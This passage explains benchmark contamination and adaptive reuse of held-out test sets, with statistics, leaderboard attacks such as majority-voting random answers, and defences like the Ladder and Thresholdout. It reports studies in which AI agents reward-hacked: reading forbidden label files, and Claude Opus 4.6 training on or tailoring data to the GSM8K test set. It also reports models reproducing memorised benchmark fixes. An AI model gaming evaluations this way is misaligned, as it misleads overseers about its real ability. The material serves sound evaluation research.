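Several of these problems occurred together in SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 as a more reliable selection of SWE-bench tasks. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the tasks.

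OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution, such as the name of a function that the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task had not requested. OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, so these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full set of 500. If no legitimate solution could pass them, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that.

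OpenAI also looked for memorised solutions by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's ID number.

The two problems made each other worse. A programmer who fixes the bug in another way will fail a test that requires an unstated function name, but a model that has memorised the official fix will pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task didn't clearly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the setting had been added around version 4.1 of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the improvement in the best score over the previous six months.

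SWE-ABS showed that other tests on the same benchmark were too lenient. The score therefore counted some wrong patches as successes and some correct ones as failures, and gave an advantage to models that had seen the answers. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it. The evidence shows that exposure helped, but OpenAI didn't compare gains on the benchmark with gains on held-out tasks, so it couldn't tell how much of the recent progress was real.

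OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because the company's tests for contamination had found fewer and milder cases there. Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks models independently, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from project histories.

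The best score on those public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can score above 70% only by passing some of the broken ones. Some are easy to pass because their tests are too lenient, which engineers judged to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. Others have tests that enforce an unstated requirement, which a model has to guess, remember or look up to pass.

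A natural next step would be to compare models' gains on the sound tasks with their gains on the broken ones. Outsiders can't do that yet because OpenAI has not released its verdicts on individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

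## How held-out cases become targets

Held-out cases give an unbiased measurement the first time a team uses them. If the team dislikes the result, changes the training and tests again on the same cases, the first score has influenced the second version, even though nobody has read the cases or added them to the training data. This is called adaptive reuse, and after enough rounds the held-out cases in effect become a second benchmark.

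Each score reveals a little about the held-out cases. A score on 500 cases can take 501 values, so it gives the team at most about 9 bits of information. When the team compares the scores of two versions, it learns which one does better on these cases. The scores alone can't show whether that version is better in general or just happens to suit these 500 cases.

Reusing held-out cases also hides evidence of over-optimisation, because it raises the measured held-out gain and so shrinks the gap between that and the benchmark gain. In the earlier example, a model gained 18 points on the benchmark and 3 on held-out cases, a gap of 15. If the team trains ten versions that are all as good as that model and reports the one with the best held-out score, the held-out gain will on average appear to be more than 6 points and the gap less than 12.

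### The luck of selection

The extra points come from choosing the highest of ten scores. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, its score on 500 cases has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. A single version is about as likely to score too high as too low, but the best of ten equally good, independent versions scores too high by an average of 1.54 standard errors, or 3.4 points. For the best of a hundred, the average is 2.51 standard errors, or 5.5 points.

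The table gives the average inflation, in points, for versions with a true accuracy of 60%.

| Number of cases | Best of 10 versions | Best of 100 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13.5 | 21.4 |
| 500 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| 5,000 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 50,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Testing ten times as many versions of a model inflates the best score less than using a tenth as many test cases. A year's AIME exam has only 30 questions, so picking the highest-scoring of ten versions can produce what looks like a major advance.

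Public leaderboards select in the same way among many teams' models. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates how much this inflates the winners' scores. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, but seven of those rises were smaller than the amount by which luck has probably inflated the current leaders' scores. Some of the seven may still have been real improvements, but the leaderboard alone couldn't show that. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

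If the versions differ in quality, choosing the best score also selects for quality, as with the regressional effect. The team is then right to choose the highest-scoring version, but it needs new cases to measure its quality.

### Why similar versions inflate less

These figures assume that the versions succeed and fail independently. Ten copies of a model that always gives the same answers would get the same score, so choosing the best one would not inflate the score by luck. Versions from a single project are usually somewhere between independent and identical.

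In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues measured how often two models were both right or both wrong about the same photograph in ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Across all 2,145 pairs of 66 models, this agreement averaged 85%, compared with the 62% expected if models of the same accuracy had made their mistakes independently. The researchers also found high agreement among the model versions produced by automated searches on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten categories.

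Versions' scores can differ only because of cases on which the versions disagree, and the inflation in the best score is roughly proportional to the square root of the share of such cases. Two independent versions with 60% accuracy would agree on 52% of cases, and the best of ten such versions would score about 3.4 points too high on 500 cases. If each pair agrees on 85% of cases instead, the inflation falls to about 1.9 points, and at 95% agreement it falls to about 1.1 points.

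ImageNet's large test set helps even more. By a standard calculation, researchers could test 257,397 models on its 50,000 photographs and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for similarity between the models raised that number about fourfold. But both figures apply only if nobody uses earlier scores to choose later models.

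### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows how much information scores can leak when someone does use them. In a typical machine-learning contest, the host publishes the test questions but withholds the answers. Contestants submit a list of answers, and the host returns a score. Suppose the host scores 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant does the following:

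1. Submit 1,000 lists of random answers.
2. Record the score of each list. Most will be within a point of 50%.
3. Discard every list that scored below 50%.
4. For each question, submit the answer that most of the remaining lists gave.

About 500 lists remain, and on average each is right on about 50.6% of the questions. The extra 0.6 points makes little difference in one list, but a majority vote combines the advantages of all 500. By my calculation, the final list will be right on about 61% of the scored questions, although the contestant hasn't read any of them. The best single list among the 1,000 would score only about 52.6%.

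An attacker doesn't need to know which labels count towards the leaderboard, but the final list has no advantage on the ones that don't. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted. On the other 8,000, the final list did about as well as guessing.

Choosing the best of k submitted lists on n scored questions inflates the score roughly in proportion to √(log k/n), whereas the attack inflates it in proportion to √(k/n) until the score nears its maximum. The vote would score about 54% with 100 random lists and about 71% with 4,000. Blum and Hardt also propose a scoring rule that largely withstands the attack.

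Random answers wouldn't work on a programming benchmark, because random text is almost never a working patch, but a team can inflate its score in a similar way by accident if it keeps each change that raises the score and builds on it. Suppose a model solves 60% of 500 cases, and each small change to it alters about 10 results at random without affecting its true accuracy. The team keeps a change if the score rises and undoes it otherwise. At first, each trial adds about a quarter of a point on average. If each altered case gets a fresh 60% chance of success, the score will be about 4 points too high after 20 trials and about 12 points too high after 100. That is more than twice the inflation from choosing the best of 100 independent versions. The similarity between successive versions gives little protection, because the lucky changes accumulate.

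### Test sets that survived years of reuse

Researchers have found much less damage in practice than these calculations might suggest. Recht and colleagues, who collected the new ImageNet photographs described earlier, also built a new test set for CIFAR-10. By then, researchers had been tuning models to the original test sets for almost a decade. Models lost 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet photographs.

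Such a drop can have three causes. The models may have adapted to the old test set, the new images may be harder, or the new sample may be unrepresentative by chance. Recht and colleagues ruled out chance, because it would move a score on 10,000 new photographs by only about one point. To separate the other two causes, they compared models from different years. If years of tuning had only fitted the models to the old photographs, the newer models' lead over the older ones should have shrunk on the new photographs.

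The later model's lead over AlexNet did not shrink on the new photographs. AlexNet, the network that began the deep-learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% accuracy on the original photographs to 44.0% on the new ones, while the model that scored highest on the originals fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The later model therefore beat AlexNet by 26.4 points on the original photographs and 28.2 points on the new ones, so the gap in gains is −1.8 points. Across all the models, rankings hardly changed, and each additional point on the original test set went with 1.11 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.69 on the new CIFAR-10 set.

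Recht and colleagues conclude that adaptation is an unlikely explanation for the drops. Engstrom and colleagues later showed that most of the ImageNet drop came from the way the new photographs were matched to the old. The slopes are weaker evidence against adaptation than they look, because harder photographs leave more room for improvement. Progress since AlexNet removed 61% of errors on the old photographs but only 50% on the new ones, so some adaptation is possible. The stable rankings are stronger evidence against adaptation, because a model that led mainly by being adapted to the old photographs should have fallen behind on the new ones.

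#### Evidence from Kaggle

A random split avoids the problem of unequal difficulty. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, usually divides each test set at random into a public part, which it uses for a running leaderboard, and a private part, which determines the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared contestants' scores on the two parts in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They found little sign of adaptive overfitting. Even among the best submissions, any effect was typically less than one point of accuracy.

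There were exceptions, but most had an obvious cause. One contest had received 3,528 submissions on a test set of only 500 examples, 400 of them public. In another, on decoding brain recordings, the host had split the data by person rather than at random, so the two parts differed by more than chance.

Kaggle contestants also had good reason not to overfit, because the private score decided the winner. A company that advertises a benchmark score has less reason to avoid overfitting, since the public score is the one its customers see.

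Automated searches seem less safe. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined searches for the best training settings and found *overtuning* in about 40% of them, meaning that the search chose settings that did worse on new data than ones it had already found. Neural networks were among the more susceptible models.

### Testing many variants in private

Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by having people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their own prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It reports an undisclosed policy that let a few providers test many variants privately and release only the best. It also found that one provider had tested 27 private variants before a public release, and that providers could withdraw scores they didn't want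 to publish.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena says that any provider may submit as many private variants as the site has capacity for, and that larger companies submit more because they develop more models. It adds that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, a rival developer involved in the study. It also points out that two disputed ratings, 1069 and 1054, had overlapping margins of error and may reflect no real difference.

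The overlap is a good reason not to read much into that one comparison, but selective publication can still do harm. A provider that publishes the highest of several noisy scores tends to publish one that luck has raised. With a margin of error of ±20 points, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good, independent variants would score about 20 points too high on average. If Arena ratings work like chess ratings, that is equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons against an equal opponent. Closely related variants would inflate the score less. Rating the chosen variant again using only new votes would remove this bias.

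New votes wouldn't remove an advantage gained by learning what Arena's voters like. Cohere argues that private testing leads developers to focus on Arena-specific measures instead of real progress. According to The Decoder, Arena's operators consider it good to optimise for millions of people's preferences. Both may be partly right. A model that learns to please voters may also become more useful, but OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o showed that quick approval is an imperfect proxy for quality.

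The evidence from Arena is consistent with that from Kaggle. Kaggle contestants could reuse the public cases, but they couldn't try many submissions against the private ones and publish the best result. Repeated testing does much less damage when the final score comes from cases that haven't influenced the choice of submission.

### Hardt's explanation, and what has changed

Moritz Hardt co-wrote the papers on the random-answer attack, model similarity and Kaggle. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". His work suggests that benchmarks drove progress despite heavy reuse partly because researchers didn't exploit the scores as an attacker would.

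Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse may do little harm if people use a test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best. Such people would ignore most of the information in the scores. If someone tests 1,000 equally good, independent models in turn, only about seven or eight will set a new record, counting the first. A researcher who responds only to clear records therefore has few opportunities to adapt to the test set, whereas the attacker uses hundreds of scores that set no record.

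Similarity between models also helped limit overfitting. Mania and colleagues list other possible reasons from related work: researchers may make little use of old results, and a test with many possible answers is harder to overfit than one with two. They expect the full explanation to combine several of these.

This account fits cases where everyone trains on the same data and a test set influences models mainly through its scores. Developers of language models train on text from across the web, which may contain the test itself. They can also train models on tasks similar to the test, in different amounts for different models. This can change the models' rankings, which had remained stable on ImageNet. Hardt's later work with Dominguez-Olmedo and Dorner showed that such training explained most of the newer models' lead on two benchmarks.

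Developers may also learn far more from a test than its score. A failed attempt at a programming task may contain thousands of words, and someone who reads it can write training problems that target the same weaknesses. Training on those problems may improve the model at the whole category of task or only at tasks very like those in the test, and searching the training data for copied test cases won't show which.

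Many current benchmarks are also small. HumanEval has 164 problems and SWE-bench Verified has 500, compared with 50,000 photographs in the original ImageNet test. A developer with a copy of a public benchmark can also run it thousands of times, with no contest host counting the submissions. So although the success of older benchmarks is a good reason to doubt that reuse always ruins a test, it gives little reason to assume that reuse is harmless for language models.

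### Do private benchmarks last longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between the public and private ones. They call a benchmark *saturated* when it can no longer reliably distinguish the best models and those models' scores are near the highest it seems to allow. By their measure, 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation. If published test cases were the main problem, private benchmarks should have stayed useful for longer.

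The comparison includes 56 public benchmarks but only four private ones, so it could easily have missed a large difference. Even if only one in five private benchmarks tended to saturate, there would be an 18% chance of finding at least two saturated among four. The result is some evidence that secrecy isn't enough to keep a benchmark useful, but it doesn't show that secrecy makes no difference.

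The total of 29 also depends heavily on how the researchers measured uncertainty. Their index compares the scores of the first and fifth models using the formula exp(−R²), where R is the difference between the scores divided by its standard error. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they treat a benchmark with n cases as if it had only √n. On MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The researchers count its 500 questions as about 22, which gives an index of 0.92, or very high saturation. With all 500 questions, the same formula gives about 0.14, which they would call low. When they used the full number of cases for all 60 benchmarks, the benchmarks' order changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same category.

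#### Leakage or progress

Saturation by itself is not evidence of leakage or progress, because the index measures only how close the top scores are. Models may bunch together because they have mastered the task, they have all seen the answers, or the test is too small to separate them. They can also bunch well below full marks. On LiveBench, which its designers update regularly to limit contamination, the top five models were within 1.1 points of each other at around 79%, and the index was 0.99.

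Akhtar and colleagues found that older benchmarks and those with fewer cases tended to be more saturated. They suggest that repeated optimisation against the same test may be responsible, but acknowledge that they haven't identified the cause. Older tests could also be more saturated because models have improved since the tests were released. The simple trend with age was modest and not statistically significant. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old.

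If private benchmarks saturate as quickly as public ones, published answers can't fully explain the saturation. Other possible causes include real progress and adaptive reuse. To help tell these apart, evaluators could write new cases that match a saturated private benchmark, then test older and newer models on both sets. If the newer models' lead is just as large on the new cases, most of the progress is probably real. If much of the lead disappears, the private cases have probably become a target.

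### Agents that tune without supervision

AI agents can now train, test and revise models on their own. An agent that spends ten minutes on each experiment can complete about 30 in five hours. Suppose it tests 30 independent versions, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on the same 150 questions. The highest-scoring version will appear to be about 7.6 points better than it is, even if the agent breaks no rules.

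In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) studied how agents behave when they can see a public test score but not the score on a hidden set. They gave seven agents small prediction problems, each with a planted shortcut that raised the public score but was useless on the hidden set. Two AI judges classified the final solution as *reward hacking*, meaning it raised the score illegitimately, in an average of 57.1% of runs. A warning against such shortcuts lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points.

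One of the problems isolates overfitting to the score. Its labels are coin flips unrelated to the data, so no method can do better than 50% on new cases. The agents could open the file containing the public labels, although their instructions allowed them to use the labels only through the scoring program. They often used the labels directly anyway, to compare models or search for good combinations. The judges classified 16.3% of the solutions to this problem as reward hacking. The public score was typically 25 points higher than the hidden score in those solutions, and half a point higher in the others.

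The smallest version of each problem had 100 examples, only 20 of which were for public testing. If 100 models each guessed the results of 20 coin flips at random, the best would get about 77% right on average. An agent could therefore produce an apparently impressive result without opening the file, by trying many useless models and keeping the best.

In PostTrainBench, agents tune a language model towards a benchmark. Prasad and colleagues used this setup in preliminary runs but removed the rules against specific kinds of cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in two of three runs on GSM8K, a school maths benchmark. It trained on the test set in one run, and in the other it inspected the test set and changed its training data accordingly.

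The second kind of cheating can be much harder to detect. If the agent writes new problems on the same topics and in the same style as the test, a search for copied questions may find nothing. The training may teach the model some real maths, but the test no longer independently measures how much. Evaluators would have to inspect what the agent read and did, or test the model on cases the agent couldn't have seen.

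When the researchers added an instruction to log every experiment, the agent didn't cheat in any of three further runs, and its average score fell from 79.1% to 70.7%. With so few runs, the absence of cheating could easily be chance. If two of six runs involve cheating, both will be in the group of three without the instruction 20% of the time, even if the instruction has no effect. In the main experiments, more than half of the runs in which agents kept a log still ended in reward hacking.

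## Keeping held-out cases usable

Writing new held-out cases for every decision would cost too much, so most teams have to reuse some. They can keep these cases usable for longer by planning how often to use each one, how much information to take from each use, when to replace it and who should hold it.

### Dividing the cases

Before tuning begins, a team can divide its held-out cases at random into three sets. It uses the *daily set* for ordinary decisions, such as which training data to keep. Every few weeks it uses the *check set* to find out whether gains on the daily set are real. It tests the model on the *final set* once, after choosing the version to release, and publishes the result.

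The final set should usually be the largest because the published claim depends on it alone. The daily set can be imprecise because a team has two later chances to catch a mistake. Suppose the team splits 3,000 cases into a daily set of 400, a check set of 600 and a final set of 2,000. If tuning changes the results on 27% of cases, as in the earlier example, the team has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 7.2 points on the daily set, 5.9 on the check set and 3.2 on the final set.

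If the team dislikes the final result and goes back to tuning, it needs a new final set. It can reuse the old one as a check set or a daily set, but it can't move cases in the other direction.

ARC Prize, a non-profit, divides its ARC-AGI puzzles in a similar way. Anyone can practise on the public tasks. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC-AGI-2 also has 120 "semi-private" tasks and 120 private ones. In the 2025 contest, ARC Prize used the semi-private tasks for the running standings and the private tasks to choose the winners. Contestants had to share their solutions before seeing their final scores, so they couldn't use those scores to revise them.

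The team should also log every use of every set, including failed runs and tests by automated agents. Each entry should record the date, the model version, the set, what people saw (an average, the result for each case or the model's full attempts) and the decision that followed. The test software should write the entries automatically, because people forget to record quick checks. The number of versions in the log gives a rough idea of how much luck may have inflated the best score.

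### Limiting what each use reveals

Suppose a team tests ten versions on the 600-case check set and learns only whether each one beats the current best by 3 points. Ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible sequences, so they could lead the team to at most 1,024 different final versions. For a version fixed in advance, the chance that its score is more than 10 points from its true accuracy is at most about 1 in 81,000. For the team's final version, the chance is at most 1,024 times that, or about 1.3%, however the team used the answers.

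Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) describe this kind of argument in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. A 10-point tolerance is wide, but the same argument would give no guarantee if the team saw ten exact scores, because there would be far too many possible histories.

#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt apply a similar idea to leaderboards. In their Ladder algorithm, the host sets a margin in advance, say 2 points, and does the following for each submission:

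1. Score the submission on the hidden cases.
2. Compare the result with the best score released so far.
3. If the new score is more than 2 points higher, release it, rounded to the nearest multiple of 2.
4. Otherwise, release the old best score again.

If the best score is 62 and a new submission scores 63.5, the contestant sees 62 and can't tell whether the submission was slightly better or much worse. If it scores 64.7, the contestant sees 64. The released score rises by at least two points at a time, so it can rise only about 50 times before it reaches 100. The host therefore reveals little about the held-out cases, even if thousands of people submit.

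With k submissions and n cases, the error in the best score is at most roughly proportional to the cube root of log(kn)/n. This holds however contestants choose their submissions, if the host drew the cases independently from the population of interest and contestants learn nothing else about them. But the guarantee is very loose for small benchmarks. For 100 submissions and the best choice of margin, Blum and Hardt's theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the released score is within about 42 points of the true value on 500 cases, and within about 9 points on 50,000. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the theoretical error rate by adding randomness.

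The Ladder does much better in practice. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best one. It largely withstood their random-answer attack. When they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the top ten barely changed, so withholding small improvements seems to do honest contestants little harm.

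The automatic margin gives weaker protection against a long series of small changes. If two versions differ on 10 of 500 cases, the new one has to solve only four more than the old one, which happens by luck 17% of the time. In the earlier example, where a team kept every random change that raised its score, each trial at first added about 0.25 points by luck. The automatic margin would reduce that only to about 0.16. A fixed margin of 2 points would stop the drift, because changing ten results can't raise the score by more than 2 points.

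#### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on held-out cases with its score on cases the team can use freely. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, give the steps:

1. Calculate the model's average score on both sets.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus a little random noise, return the score on the free cases.
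3. If they differ by more, return the held-out score with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

The noise hides the influence of any single held-out case. With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth. The number of held-out cases needed for this guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, as long as the budget stays small. As with the Ladder, the held-out cases must be drawn independently from the population, and the team must have no other access to them.

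Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data whose labels no method could predict with better than 50% accuracy. They selected features that seemed to predict the labels in both the training and held-out data, then combined 500 of them into a predictor. When they reused an ordinary held-out set, they measured an accuracy of over 63%. Thresholdout's estimates stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy. In a second test, where 20 features did carry some information, the procedure still found a good predictor with Thresholdout.

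A team that uses Thresholdout while tuning a model could treat the daily set as the free cases and the check set as the held-out ones. If the two sets differ in difficulty, the team should compare gains over the untuned model instead of scores, because the difference in difficulty could otherwise use up the budget. If the model is over-optimised, the gap between the two sets will also exceed the threshold at almost every check, so the budget runs out fastest when the team most needs it.

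#### Why few leaderboards use these methods

Few language-model leaderboards use either algorithm, probably partly because their test sets are small. Suppose a team wants 100 answers, each within 5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues' formula gives about 21,500 held-out cases, which must still be multiplied by an unspecified constant. Their own experiment used looser settings than the proof requires.

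The Ladder also hides information that readers want. Someone choosing a cheap model needs its score even if that score is far from the best. Neither algorithm helps if the cases are public, since developers can train on them or run the test themselves.

Most leaderboards also publish scores for several tasks, which makes them harder to protect. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that if users can weight the tasks as they like, the number of cases needed in the worst case can grow exponentially with the number of tasks, up to about the square root of the number of submissions. Different submissions can be best under different weightings, so the leaderboard has to reveal more results.

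They demonstrated the problem by attacking saved results from four language-model benchmarks. They built thousands of fake models, each of which sent each question to one of two real models at random. They then combined the more successful ones by majority vote and checked whether the combination led on the reused cases but not on the held-out ones. This happened in 48.5% of trials when the leaderboard revealed only new record averages, and in 95.2% when it revealed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had clearly beaten. The combination never came first on the held-out cases.

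On HELM Capabilities, one of the benchmarks, requiring an improvement of more than half a point reduced these false wins from 56.0% to 8.4% with averages, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with task scores. Allouah and Duchi used up to 32,768 submissions and don't claim that ordinary development does the same damage. Still, a team loses little by reporting task scores and failed attempts only for the daily set, and a single average, with a margin, for the check set.

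### Replacing cases on a schedule

Even with these limits, a held-out set eventually needs replacing. ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark about once a year. A team whose agents run hundreds of experiments a week may need a new check set much sooner, so the number of uses in the log is a better guide to when to replace it than the set's age.

The team should run the untuned model on each new set it introduces. Suppose a tuned model scored 58% on last year's set and the untuned model scored 55%. This year's tuned model scores 52% on the new set. How to interpret that 6-point drop depends on how the same untuned model scores on the new set.

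| Untuned model on the new set | Gain on the old set | Gain on the new set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 3 | 3 | The new set is harder, and tuning helps as much as before |
| 55% | 3 | −3 | The sets are about equally hard, and this year's model is worse |
| 45% | 3 | 7 | The new set is much harder, and this year's model is better |

The untuned model hasn't changed, so it can serve as a fixed reference. If its score falls, the cause must be the cases, the test conditions or chance. The team should also run last year's tuned model on the new set. If that model's gain over the untuned model also disappears, its old gain may have come from reuse of the old cases, so this year's model may not be worse.

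The comparison only works if the untuned model stays unchanged, so the team needs to save its parameters, along with the prompts, settings and test software. A model hosted by another company is a risky reference because the company may update or withdraw it.

Keeping some old cases in each new set, perhaps 100 out of 500, helps detect accidental changes in the test. If the untuned model's score on those 100 cases moves by more than it usually does between runs, something in the software or settings has probably changed. The team shouldn't count these cases towards the tuned model's held-out gain, because it has had the most opportunity to adapt to them.

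Eventually the untuned model's scores may be too close to zero to show whether one set is harder than another. Before that happens, the team should add a stronger reference model and run both models on at least one set to link the old and new results. If it has many models and overlapping sets, the team can fit a statistical model instead. NIST, the US standards agency, has used such a model to estimate the underlying capabilities of 22 language models from their results on three benchmarks.

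### Who should hold the cases

If the developer holds the cases, it can test unreleased models quickly and cheaply. But its staff can also read the cases, and outsiders can't verify that nobody trained on them. Ganhotra gives the example of GPT-5.5. At its launch, OpenAI reported a score of 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about the tasks or how it had vetted them.

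An outside evaluator has less reason to want a high score, though it may depend on developers for money or access. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems created by Epoch AI, and received most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI kept a holdout set whose solutions OpenAI didn't have, to check OpenAI's results. AI companies also help fund ARC Prize, which discloses its donors and gives none of them special access to its hidden tasks.

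A public body can also hold the cases. In July 2026, NIST began a programme that tests volunteered models on unseen data in an isolated environment, starting with image analysis in fields such as genomics.

#### Sending private cases to the developer

A hidden test set is hard to keep secret when developers won't release their models' parameters, because the evaluator has to send each case to the developer's servers. The cases may end up in logs that staff later read or use for training. Even without the answer key, the developer can solve the problems itself or write similar ones. With a safety benchmark, it could train the model to refuse those particular requests.

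ARC Prize calls one set of its tasks semi-private because some may leak over time, even though it requires developers to agree not to retain them. It also turns off web search during tests so that a model can't send the tasks to other websites. It protects the fully private set by running contestants' programs without internet access. This excludes models available only through their developers' servers, including most of the strongest commercial ones.

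#### Splitting custody

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way to test Google's model without letting Google see the evaluators' prompts or letting the evaluators see the model's parameters. The model and the prompts go into an *enclave*, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the operator can't read. Both sides can use cryptographic checks to verify the arrangement.

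OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how two organisations used PySyft to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, the industry group behind the AILuminate safety benchmark. AILuminate also has a hidden set of prompts. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

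The pilot shows that split custody is possible with a commercial model. But the enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so evaluators still had to trust the hardware and Google's implementation. Enclaves also can't prevent adaptive reuse, so evaluators need to limit the number of tests as well as access to the prompts.

| Who holds the cases | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Fast tests of unreleased models | Outsiders can't verify that the cases stayed out of training |
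| Outside evaluator | Less incentive to raise the score | Cases may leak through the developer's servers |
| Split custody in an enclave | Neither side has to reveal its model or cases | Both must trust the hardware, and scores still reveal something |

For most teams, the simplest compromise is to keep the daily set in-house and have an outsider hold the final set.

#### Checking secret cases for errors

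Outsiders could read the SWE-bench Pro tasks that turned out to be broken, but they can't inspect a private set. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard, including those for internal benchmarks, should publish an audit trail: the results of manual reviews, any unstated requirements in the tests, the checks for leakage and a separate score on any cleaner subset.

This objection is a good reason to open part of a private set, but not all of it. The holder can publish a random sample and retire those cases. If outside reviewers find no faults in 60 randomly chosen cases, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the set is faulty. The holder can also let a few independent experts inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement, and publish every case once it retires the set. ARC Prize has a panel of academics who review its methods and security, but they don't check every result.

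Some faults in test cases do less harm when a tuned model is compared with its untuned version. If 10% of cases are impossible for both models, a true gain of 10 points on the rest is measured as 9 points overall. Faults that favour one model, such as the unstated requirements in SWE-bench Verified, are more serious.

### Recognising a worn-out set

The clearest sign that a held-out set is no longer usable is that gains on it keep rising along with gains on the benchmark, while gains on a newer set don't. Suppose a team releases versions A, B and C of a tuned model in turn, using the same held-out set to guide its decisions. It then writes a new set and runs all three versions and the untuned model on it. The table gives each version's gain over the untuned model, in points.

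| Version | Benchmark gain | Gain on the old held-out set | Gain on the new set | Gap using the old set | Gap using the new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 16 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 21 | 15 | 7 | 6 | 14 |

From A to C, the gain rose by 11 points on the benchmark and 9 on the old held-out set, but by only 1 on the new set. The gap between the benchmark gain and the held-out gain therefore grew from 4 points to 14 on the new set, but only to 6 on the old one, where the team would have seen little cause for concern.

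If the new cases were simply less sensitive to improvement, version A would probably have gained less on them than on the old ones, but it gained 6 points on both sets. With 500 cases in each set and a standard error of 2.3 points for each gain, the 8-point difference between C's gains on the two held-out sets has a 95% interval of about 2 to 14 points. B's 4-point difference could easily be chance, so the team can't tell exactly when the old set began to overstate improvement.

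ARC Prize looks for a related sign, a gap between scores on its public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so over-optimised models should do better on those, after allowing for any difference in difficulty. If the gap narrows over time, developers may have started to adapt to the semi-private tasks as well, but it can also narrow because both scores are approaching 100%.

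A team can also get an early warning of overfitting to its check set by letting staff read failed attempts on only a random half of the cases. If later versions gain 14 points on that half and 6 on the unread half, staff have probably been fixing the particular failures they read about. The unread half may still be usable for a while, and the half they read can join the daily set.
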